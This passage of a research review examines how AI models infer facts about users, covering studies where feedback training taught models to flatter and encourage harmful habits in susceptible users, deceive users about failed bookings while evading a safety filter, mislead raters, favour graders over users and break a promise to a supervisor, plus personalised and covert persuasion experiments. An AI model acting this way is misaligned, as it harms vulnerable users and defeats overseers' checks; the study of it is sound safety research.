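A model can exploit almost nobody if it is mediocre at telling which users are susceptible, but most of the susceptible group if it is very good at it. The real figures would depend on how the hints are distributed, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on assuming bell curves, because a model with more information can always ignore the extra information and do no worse.

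The threshold of 49 depends on how users score flattery. If the other users scored it −0.1 instead of −1, flattery would increase expected approval at any likelihood ratio above 4.9. The smaller penalty may be closer to real ratings, since people who find a chatbot's praise slightly irritating probably don't bother to rate it.

### Simulated users

The derivation describes the best policy, which training might never find. A safety-trained model may produce harmful flattery so rarely that it has nothing to reinforce. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained assistant from Meta. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a form of preference optimisation that needs only single responses marked good or bad, like those a thumbs-up button supplies.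 Each round had four steps:

1. The current model talked to simulated users, starting from openings that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. There were about 128,000 openings in all.
2. A second language model took the user's point of view and rated the responses from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. They trained the model on these examples and started the next round with the new version.

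They did this in four settings, and at first made every user susceptible.

| Setting | What the simulated user wanted | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A ticket, though the booking tool always failed out of the user's sight | Claim to have booked it, or talk the user out of going |
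| Action advice | Advice on a risky step, such as trying smoking | Leave out the risks |
| Political questions | A view on a divisive issue | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's position |

The starting model behaved well in most of these conversations, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling problem was thinking of taking medicine from work to sell. The trained model praised the plan and explained how to keep colleagues from noticing. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became much more harmful.

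Not every user seeking therapy would realistically approve of such advice, so Williams and colleagues then trained the model on a mix of susceptible users and others. Notes at the start of each conversation suggested that susceptible users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while advising everyone else appropriately. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of susceptible users fell.

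The derivation predicts this result because notes like these are nearly perfect cues, with a likelihood ratio far above 49. The experiment also shows that a simple training method can find the targeted policy from a safe starting point, even when 98% of users give no encouragement.

Another comparison shows that the notes caused the difference. One user, a restaurant owner, had been off methamphetamine for three days and wondered whether a small amount would get him through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, a model trained on a mix of users, 10% of them susceptible, told him to take it. When the researchers changed only his character traits, making him willing to examine his addiction, the same model urged him not to. They had asked the model to write out its reasons before answering, and in the harmful case one reason was that validating his beliefs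 would keep him coming back. Most of the written reasoning, however, justified harmful advice as good for the user. The change in advice is better evidence than the written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reaches its answer and was produced under a prompt that strongly encouraged the model to state motives.

### Safeguards that made the behaviour harder to see

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, one of which was to mix ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when this made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, it reduced the harmful behaviour only slightly. But it improved the models' scores on public safety tests, which could mislead a developer who relied on them.

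The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it judged harmful before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead deceived users by discouraging them from travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this, although its instructions classed hiding errors from the user as deceptive.

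The filter caught most of the openly harmful therapy conversations, but the model still learned to produce them. It had trained only on borderline examples and apparently generalized from those to openly harmful ones. If so, developers can't make ratings safe just by deleting the worst examples, because the remaining ones still reward milder forms of the same behaviour.

Standard tests also missed the behaviour. The researchers used a test of toxic language and two sycophancy tests that Sharma, Tong and colleagues introduced in 2023. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained models scored the same as the starting model. The derivation predicts this, since the test questions contain no cue that the user is susceptible. Scores were also often unchanged when every user was susceptible, which needs another explanation because training gave those models no incentive to limit the behaviour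 to certain users. The sycophancy tests ask for quiz answers and for feedback on poems, arguments and mathematics, so they may be too different from conversations about addiction.

### How artificial were the users?

Real users don't come with notes describing them as gullible, so Williams and colleagues tested other cues, this time with equal numbers of the two kinds of user. When they removed the notes but left fairly clear signs in the user's message, the model learned the harmful behaviour faster. When the signs were faint, the model struggled to distinguish the groups based on one message but did so easily over two turns.

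In another version, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour. Susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to give harmful advice to people who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that a word like "gullible" may at first make a model more careful. Liking red doesn't make someone susceptible, so the model didn't have to represent susceptibility itself, only some trait that went with it.

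In the hardest version, both kinds of user began the conversation identically, so the model could tell who was susceptible only from how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users.

That difference would probably not be enough to sustain targeting if susceptible users were rare. With equal numbers of the two groups and the rewards in the worked example, flattery earns more reward on average whenever the likelihood ratio is above 1. Here the ratio was 3.75 (75 to 20). If a model kept the same habits in a population with 2% susceptible users, only about 7% of the people it treated harmfully would be susceptible, and the ratings of the rest would train the behaviour away. Some conversations may have contained much stronger clues than the average, and targeting could survive in those. Williams and colleagues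 expect the two rates to depend on how common susceptible users are. Their 2% result relied on obvious cues, and their results with faint cues relied on a 50% share. They did not test the most realistic case, in which susceptible users are rare and the cues are faint.

Real users sometimes approve of conversations that could harm them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Claude without reading them directly. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. They also looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that weren't their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up than the baseline. A reward model trained to favour helpful,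 honest and harmless responses also sometimes preferred the riskier response.

This is the best evidence that the simulated ratings resemble some real ones. It is indirect, because the analysis measured only the potential for harm and not all users rate their conversations. Vulnerable people are also not always susceptible, and may be quick to notice bad advice about their own problems. If the susceptible group were one in 300, and everyone else rated flattery down as strongly as that group rated it up, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 299. The required ratio would be lower if everyone else rated flattery down less strongly.

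### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Some developers train on ratings from live users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts how often users will give a response a "Love" reaction. Over ten past updates to an assistant, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the reactions users gave. The paper recommends combining the reward model with other checks, because on its own it would give too much weight to a narrow quality, mainly positive tone.

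OpenAI had a public failure with this kind of signal. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's background instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

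According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable responses, so they probably amplified the shift. The notes that ChatGPT keeps about users made the sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that they did so in general.

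The checks before release failed in a way one would expect from the derivation. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. But such trials measure ratings and usage, so they are a poor check on a model trained to earn good ratings. OpenAI's automatic tests also generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

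This shows that user approval can push a widely used model towards sycophancy, even when it is only one reward among several. It doesn't show that the model singled out susceptible users. OpenAI describes a general change in behaviour, which users noticed within days, and doesn't report whether some kinds of user got worse advice than others. If the model had flattered only 2% of its users, the flattery would have been much harder to notice, in a trial or after release.

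### When the rater is not the user

Paid raters usually leave little trace of themselves in the text they judge, so *q* in the worked example would stay near 2%, and flattery that only a few raters like would never raise the expected reward. As Williams and colleagues point out, training on such ratings can exploit only weaknesses that raters share on average. The exception is when the raters hold the conversations themselves, as they did for some of Anthropic's early data.

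Shared weaknesses could still be a serious problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then gave people three minutes to judge whether a story answer was correct, and ten minutes to judge a program. RLHF raised people's approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly raised the share of outputs that were correct. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong output.

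| Task and source of reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model built for the task | 41% | 65% |
| Stories, reward model built from general preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, the two simplest checks | 30% | 48% |

After training, the models defended wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. Their faulty programs were harder to read and more often passed the checks people wrote for them.

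Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for this experiment. The code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the story at all, so it could only reward an argument for sounding right, whether or not the answer was correct.

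They repeated the training for the general-preference reward model, using the full stories and a newer Llama model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so some of the difference may come from the newer model or their other changes. They did not repeat the tests with people. The programming task had a milder version of the same fault, since the code truncated about a third of the problems.

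The 2024 figures are therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads its raters. This also weakens the case for the simulations, because Williams and colleagues had cited Wen and colleagues' study as support from real people. Carroll, a lead author of the simulations, later co-wrote the critique. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on user ratings.

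The flawed experiment may still closely resemble some real uses. A user who asks about a medical symptom or a tax rule often can't check the answer and rates it on how convincing it sounds, much as the reward model did without the story. Everyone is susceptible on subjects they know little about. To exploit this, a model would need to estimate the user's expertise, and evidence from shopping conversations suggests that models do this poorly.

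### The user's mind or the grader's

A user's approval affects training only if it affects the reward. In much of post-training, the reward comes from a reward model or a program, and a model could score higher by working out what this grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do this.

They gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs by training them on invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that OpenAI's automatic graders prefer one style of code and that users prefer another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then wrote code for tasks that didn't mention either preference. If $R$ is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

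$$\text{gap}=R(\text{graders want }f,\text{ users don't})-R(\text{users want }f,\text{ graders don't})$$

A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over the other party's. The two parties must have opposing preferences because, when Højmark and colleagues described only one party's preference in earlier trials, models often inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing.

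They applied the test to four checkpoints from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. On average over 14 coding tests, the later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users. Their choices in conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership changed comparatively little, so the models hadn't just become more responsive to anything they had read. In one case, a late checkpoint answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader rewarded even ones.

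The effect extended to honesty in another test, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In this test, the documents put the grader in conflict with OpenAI's leadership rather than with users.

| Checkpoint | Believes graders reward finishing the task | Believes graders reward honesty |
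|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Training that taught a model to cheat had a similar effect. The gap in favour of the grader over users was 29 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and 83 for a version that Redwood Research had trained until it learned to tamper with the tests for its code. The same kind of training raised the gap for another model, Kimi K2.5, only from 0 to 7.

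These results come mostly from short coding tasks, and the evidence on successive checkpoints comes from a single run. The "users" in the documents were software developers in general, so the experiment doesn't show that o3 set aside what it had inferred about the person it was talking to. The odd-number case is an example the researchers picked out.

The results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend more on its representation of the grader without changing its representation of the user. A probe for the user's traits would miss this. When users rate their own conversations, the user is the grader, so a model that adapts its answers to please the user will behave the same in training as one that adapts them to please the grader. The two would behave differently only if the grader were not the user, for example if a reward model scored flattery highly when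 the user had asked for bluntness.

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on habits of satisfying the user in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in tasks that resemble those in its reinforcement learning. Some sycophancy may not be aimed at either the user or a grader. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see the answer, a user's false belief still influenced the answer about as much.

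A model that adapts its behaviour to what its grader rewards is most dangerous to susceptible users when their own approval is the grade. A strict grader that penalises harmful flattery should protect them during training. But the late o3 checkpoint usually kept its promise only when it had learned that graders reward honesty, so that protection might not last in conversations a model treats as ungraded.

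## Whether knowing the person makes AI more persuasive

A model's inferences about a user might also help it change that person's mind. In experiments with people so far, giving a model facts about a person has usually made it only slightly more persuasive. Current models seem to persuade mainly by producing many relevant claims, which they can do for anyone. There is much less evidence on how much more persuasive they become by using what they learn about a person during a conversation.

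A political campaign could tell a model in advance that the user is, for example, a retired nurse who votes Conservative. Without such a profile, the model could infer the same facts from what the user writes. It could also adjust to the user's replies without inferring anything about who they are, dropping an argument that annoyed them and pursuing one they half accepted. Most experiments have varied only the facts supplied in advance.

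### When tailoring an argument can help

Tailoring works only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model argues for spending more on public transport. Its audience is half drivers and half non-drivers, and it has two arguments, which move opinion by these amounts on a 100-point scale:

| Argument | Drivers | Non-drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Less traffic | 10 | 8 |
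| Less pollution | 7 | 9 |

If the model uses the traffic argument on everyone, it moves opinion by 9 points on average. If it knows who drives and picks the better argument for each person, the average is 9.5. In general, the gain from perfect knowledge is

$$G=\sum_g w_g\max_a e(a,g)-\max_a\sum_g w_g\,e(a,g)$$

where $w_g$ is the share of people in group *g* and $e(a,g)$ is the effect of argument *a* on that group. If one argument works best on every group, the gain is zero, however much the model knows about people.

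In this example, a wrong guess about which argument suits someone moves them by only 7.5 points on average, so tailoring beats giving everyone the traffic argument only if more than 75% of guesses are right. If the model has room to make both arguments, it may gain nothing by guessing, because each person will see the one that suits them anyway.

### The largest test of personalisation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured the gain with 76,977 people in the UK. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, explained their view in writing, and discussed it with one of 19 models that had instructions to change their mind. They then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers personalised the models in three ways:

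1. They added the participant's initial rating and written explanation to the model's prompt.
2. They fine-tuned models on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with personal information. This included the person's rating and explanation, and nine further items such as age, education, party and trust in AI.
3. They trained a reward model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change the person's opinion most, and gave it the same personal information.

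The three methods had similar effects, and none added more than one point in any of the studies. The table compares their pooled effect with those of other changes. The middle column shows how far the models moved opinion without the change. Hackenburg and colleagues added this baseline for most of these comparisons in a later version of the paper.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
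|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, developers' own models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Ten times the training compute (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.50 |

Personalisation made the models about 5% more persuasive, while one instruction to use facts made them 27% more persuasive. Training for persuasion with a reward model helped open models a great deal, but it helped the developers' own models by only 0.63 points, which is not much more than personalisation did.

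The unpersonalised models also had some information about the person. They could read everything the participant wrote during the conversation, and people discussing their own opinions tend to explain them. The experiment therefore measures how much a profile adds to what a conversation already reveals, not how well a model would do with no information about the person.

### What the 81% figure compares

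The best-known evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They ran 600 short online debates with 900 people on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant argued a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another participant. In some debates, the opponent received information about the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

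The outcome was the odds that a participant agreed more strongly with the opponent's side after the debate than before it. The table compares each condition with debates between two people who had no personal information about each other.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal information | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
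| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

The 81% therefore combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 personal information. Dividing one set of odds by the other isolates the second effect:

$$\frac{1.812}{1.219}\approx 1.49$$

Giving GPT-4 personal information about the person it was debating raised the odds of that person reaching a given level of agreement by about 49%. Someone with a 50% chance of reaching that level after debating the ordinary GPT-4 would have about a 60% chance after debating the personalised one. This difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), so the true effect could be much smaller.

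The human opponents were also a weak comparison, since they were paid participants with a few minutes to defend a position they might not hold. In an earlier version of the study, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), people who debated another person moved 0.22 points away from their opponent's view on a five-point scale, while those who debated the personalised GPT-4 moved 0.14 points towards its view, a smaller effect than the odds suggest.

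Some later papers treat the whole 81% as the benefit of personalisation. Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, write that models were about 80% more persuasive when they had their opponent's demographics. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, mention the human baseline once but elsewhere describe the 81% as the gain from personalisation. They relied on this reading in deciding to personalise every text their models wrote.

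Timm and colleagues' own experiment doesn't isolate personalisation either. When GPT-4o-mini used people's demographics and personality and could invent statistics, it moved them towards its side in 51% of debates, compared with 32% for static arguments written by humans. The difference could come from the personal information, the invented statistics or the interactive format. The study also had only 33 participants.

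Even 49% is hard to reconcile with the tiny effect that Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found. Chance may explain part of the gap, since each of Salvi and colleagues' four types of opponent took part in only 150 debates. The format may matter too. Salvi and colleagues' participants argued an assigned side, so their messages revealed little about what they really thought, and a profile would have added more information. GPT-4 also had instructions to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it had to choose an argument, whereas the models in the larger study had room for several. Nobody has tested these explanations, but they fit the transport example, in which knowing the audience matters most when there is room for only one argument.

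### Correct and false personalisation

A model that infers facts about a user will get some of them wrong, so the effect of wrong inferences matters as much as the effect of correct ones. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured both in two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant read six short social media posts asking for donations to cancer charities, and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 wrote half the posts and people wrote the rest.

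Some posts addressed people of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, while others addressed no particular group. A third kind, the falsely personalised posts, addressed people very different from the participant, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might read a post aimed at young, secular, left-leaning women.

In the first experiment, correct personalisation did not significantly increase donations compared with generic posts, while false personalisation reduced them. In the second, correct personalisation helped. The donation figures below combine posts by GPT-4.5 and by people, while the ratings cover only GPT-4.5's posts.

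| Second experiment | Correct | Generic | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bonus donated per post | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% |
| Persuasiveness of GPT-4.5's posts (1 to 7) | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 |

Personalising could raise donations and, at worst, barely lowered them. In the ratings, GPT-4.5 gained nothing from personalising when it was right and lost about 0.4 points when it was wrong. Donations are the better measure because they cost participants money, though only a few cents. In the second experiment, the human writers wrote their personalised posts for people like themselves, which may have helped in ways a profile wouldn't.

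False personalisation was also an extreme mistake, because it reversed nearly every attribute at once. A model that infers a profile from ordinary conversation is more likely to get some attributes right and others wrong. These partial mistakes would be common, because models infer most attributes poorly from real conversations, but neither experiment measured how they affect persuasion.

### Adjusting to the person's replies

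People who worry about persuasive AI often imagine a system that notices hesitation and presses on it, which is more responsive than using a demographic profile. The simplest evidence comes from comparing conversations with fixed messages. In a study by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), reading a 200-word argument by GPT-4o moved people's opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved them 3.60 points more.

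A conversation lets a model answer the person's objections, but it also gives the model more time and words. To separate these effects, researchers would have to keep the number of claims the same and vary only whether the model could see the person's replies.

Two of the study's eight persuasion strategies offer a more direct test. One was an instruction to draw out the person's views and listen before arguing, known as deep canvassing. The other was an instruction to connect the case to the person's moral values. Both did significantly worse than a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. This is fairly strong evidence that current models don't persuade better by first finding out about someone, at least in nine minutes. Asking questions leaves less time for arguing, so the strategies might do better in a longer relationship.

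The reward model provides some evidence that adapting to the person does help. It scored each possible reply in light of the conversation so far, so it could favour replies that suited what the person had just written. It also led open models to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation. Across the strategies, each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the reward model's 2.32-point gain. The rest could come from adapting better to the person or from choosing replies that would have worked better on anyone. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't compare the reward model with one that couldn't see the conversation.

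*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that adapts to signals people don't choose to send. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size while they talked with a GPT-4 Turbo chatbot that argued against their opinions. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received summaries of these measurements after each turn, with instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the data. Participants had two of their four conversations before learning that the chatbot could read their signals.

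In those first two conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness at 3.75 out of 7 when it had the signals and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, opinions moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's side on a seven-point scale when it had the signals. People shifted in its direction in 25 of 47 conversations with the signals, compared with 12 of 46 without them.

These are large effects, but the signals may not have caused them. When Wei and colleagues removed the data, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt. With both in place, 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% otherwise. A chatbot that asks fewer questions may seem more assertive, and might persuade better for that reason even without data such as heart rate.

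In a preliminary test, judges who compared the chatbot's replies saw signs of adaptation to emotion almost every time it had both the heart-rate data and the instruction, but only 15% of the time when it had the instruction alone. The data therefore changed what the chatbot wrote, but the test didn't measure persuasion or whether the chatbot had identified the emotion correctly. A stronger experiment would keep the instruction and sometimes give the chatbot another person's heart rate. If those replies were equally persuasive, the chatbot wouldn't need the user's real heart rate to persuade them.

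### What weak effects of targeting leave open

An average gain of 0.43 points could hide a large effect on a few people. The average would be the same if personalisation moved 2% of participants by an extra 21.5 points and had no effect on the rest. Williams and colleagues showed in simulations that training on users' ratings can teach a model to exploit a group of that size. To find such an effect, a study would have to identify the susceptible people in advance and report their results separately.

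The personalisation experiments also supplied mostly demographics and political opinions. None supplied the facts a scammer would rather know, such as that someone is lonely, recently bereaved or in debt, and none measured decisions with serious consequences for the person. Knowing that someone is afraid of being alone could help a model a great deal to keep them from ending a subscription, even if knowing their age may hardly help it argue about fossil fuels.

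A weak effect from supplying facts about the user is also little evidence of whether the model represents the user. A model may infer a person's politics from their first message, and stating them in the prompt would then change little. To test how much inferred facts contribute, researchers would need to remove them from the model's internal state, for example by steering, and measure whether the model became less persuasive. No published experiment appears to have done this with human participants.

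### Persuasion across the stages of training

If instruction tuning strengthens user models and user models aid persuasion, tuned models should persuade better than base models. Dalmiere and colleagues used 835 American participants to compare successive stages of training, but their experiment cannot answer this question because Meta had already tuned their first model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used a version altered to refuse fewer requests. It still refused to write persuasively, so they fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites until it complied. They then fine-tuned it on persuasive arguments, and lastly applied a variant of DPO to pairs of arguments that had differed in how far they changed readers' minds.

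Participants read a text on each of ten political questions and rated their agreement before and after. The control group read neutral texts. The models had each participant's demographics and political orientation, and a description of a value that mattered to that participant.

| Source of the texts | Average change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Neutral texts | 0.056 |
| Conspiracy training only | 0.103 |
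| Persuasive fine-tuning added | 0.178 |
| Preference optimisation added | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 0.055 |

Persuasive fine-tuning had a modest effect of 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimisation added almost nothing. But Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that, for open models, fine-tuning on about 9,000 persuasive conversations had no significant effect, while choosing replies with a reward model had a large one.

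The different starting points could explain the results for fine-tuning. Hackenburg and colleagues began with models trained for ordinary conversation. Dalmiere and colleagues' model had just been trained to imitate conspiracy websites, so training on well-made arguments may have partly repaired its writing. Dalmiere and colleagues also reused the fine-tuning data for preference optimisation, which therefore provided little new information, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model was trained on 56,283 conversations.

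Dalmiere and colleagues' experiment can't show whether training made the model better at using personal information, because the models always had it. But GPT-4 had the profiles too, and its texts were no more persuasive than neutral ones. A profile evidently doesn't guarantee persuasion, though fixed texts by an old model are a weak test of what current systems can do in conversation.

Ordinary post-training can also change how persuasive a model is. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were probably the same size. The share of its claims that were accurate was also 12.5 percentage points lower. OpenAI hasn't published what it changed, so outsiders can't attribute the difference to instruction tuning, preference optimisation or anything else. A direct test of instruction tuning would compare a base model with its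 tuned version, and would need a prompt that gets a fair attempt at persuasion from both.

A model's goal seems to matter more for persuasion than its knowledge of the person. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), American voters discussed policy with models that either argued for one side or answered naturally. Arguing for one side moved opinions by more than 10 percentage points compared with natural conversation. The natural conversations had no detectable effect, even though the same models tend to take partisan positions when asked about particular topics.

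### How persuasive AI is now

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared several leading models with human persuaders, including ordinary participants and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned bonuses for success. The models still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary participants did.

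The models' main advantage seems to have been the volume of information they produced. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups of human and AI persuaders. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones.

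Rapport didn't help the human persuaders much, though people are presumably better than AI at some kinds of it. In 71% of their conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. The persuaders chose their own approach, so those who relied on facts may have differed in other ways. Still, the result is consistent with the poor performance of deep canvassing by AI.

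Claude Opus 4.6 also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did. After talking with one or the other, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a conversation about something else, while the fundraisers increased them by 6.6 pence. AI's effects faded with time. Among people who returned after a median of ten months, its effect on political opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was undetectable after four and a half months.

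### Covert persuasion in ordinary use

All these participants had agreed to a conversation on a topic the researchers chose. An assistant that people use for their own purposes has fewer chances to persuade them, but it can keep trying for months and may know them well. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such an assistant with 3,160 American voters. They built it to be much like ChatGPT, and participants who already used another AI system could import their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, the assistant began covertly arguing against some participants' existing views on universal basic income whenever a conversation gave a natural opening.

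Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point of support for a monthly payment of $1,500. Another group used an ordinary assistant for the same period and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

The covert assistant had few opportunities to argue. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to it had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40% of those assigned to the covert assistant still never saw it mention the subject. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them was about 0.057 standard deviations, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. Those who did see a mention mostly saw a few passing remarks, whereas the open conversation was entirely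 about basic income.

Timing may exaggerate the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately and such effects fade. In a separate test on the same platform, participants were paid to discuss social media, and the assistant presented it favourably. The shift in opinion was 0.168 standard deviations, and was still 0.101 three weeks later. A slanted assistant can therefore have a lasting effect when people discuss the subject it is slanted on.

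The experiment provides little evidence on whether knowing the users helped the covert assistant persuade them. It knew which side each person was on, and many users had imported their preferences, but no group had a covert assistant without this information. Most people also rarely discuss basic income. A user who already talks to an assistant every evening about their marriage or savings gives it many more chances to influence them and tells it far more about themselves.

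## Tests that separate helpful adaptation from exploitation

If a model infers that a user knows little about pensions, it can help by explaining the options in simpler words, or exploit the user by giving a confident wrong answer that they have no way to check. Both responses depend on the same inference, so a probe that detected "novice" in the model's activations would give the same result in both cases. A useful test therefore has to measure what the model does with the inference and how the user fares afterwards. Few published tests vary the user in a controlled way, and none seems to measure everything needed to tell help from exploitation.

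### Criteria for acceptable adaptation

Choi and colleagues' rule of thumb is to accept an adaptation if a fully informed user would endorse it. The pension novice would presumably endorse the simple explanation and reject the wrong answer. The rule is harder to apply once a model has changed what the user believes. In Sharma and colleagues' analysis of conversations with Claude, some users adopted conspiracy theories that the model had validated, and acted on them. Most of these users expressed continued belief rather than regret, so they would probably have endorsed the conversation. They arguably weren't fully informed, but if their endorsement is discounted for that reason, someone else has to decide which of their beliefs are false, and the rule no longer rests on the user's own judgement.

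Another criterion is whether the adaptation would still work if the model disclosed it. A model loses nothing by adding "I've kept this simple because pensions seem new to you", whereas a wrong answer would fail if the model admitted that it was relying on the user's ignorance. The criterion is harder to apply when the disclosure itself adds pressure. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service assistants with instructions to steer customers towards a particular option. When the instructions described this as company policy, approved by management and the legal team, Google's Gemini models told the customer this in 11% to 29% of replies. In one reply, the assistant talked a customer out of a second opinion before spinal surgery and cited the policy as a reason to comply.

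The most direct test is whether the user ends up better off. Suppose a model persuades a smoker to quit by inventing a frightening statistic. The smoker is healthier, but only because the model deceived them. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, would count this as process harm, meaning that the model bypassed the person's ability to reason, whatever the result. Outcomes also depend partly on luck, since a user can follow sound advice about a fund and still lose money. They are therefore more informative when averaged over many users than when used to judge a single conversation.

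No single criterion handles all these cases, so a test should record several things separately. Checking accuracy would catch the invented statistic. Following users over time would catch some of the harm from false beliefs they sincerely endorse. Telling users afterwards how the model adapted to them, and asking whether they accept it, would catch some methods that are accurate and harmless but people resent.

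### The matched-user test

A matched-user test compares a model's answers to the same question from users who differ in one respect. It could work as follows:

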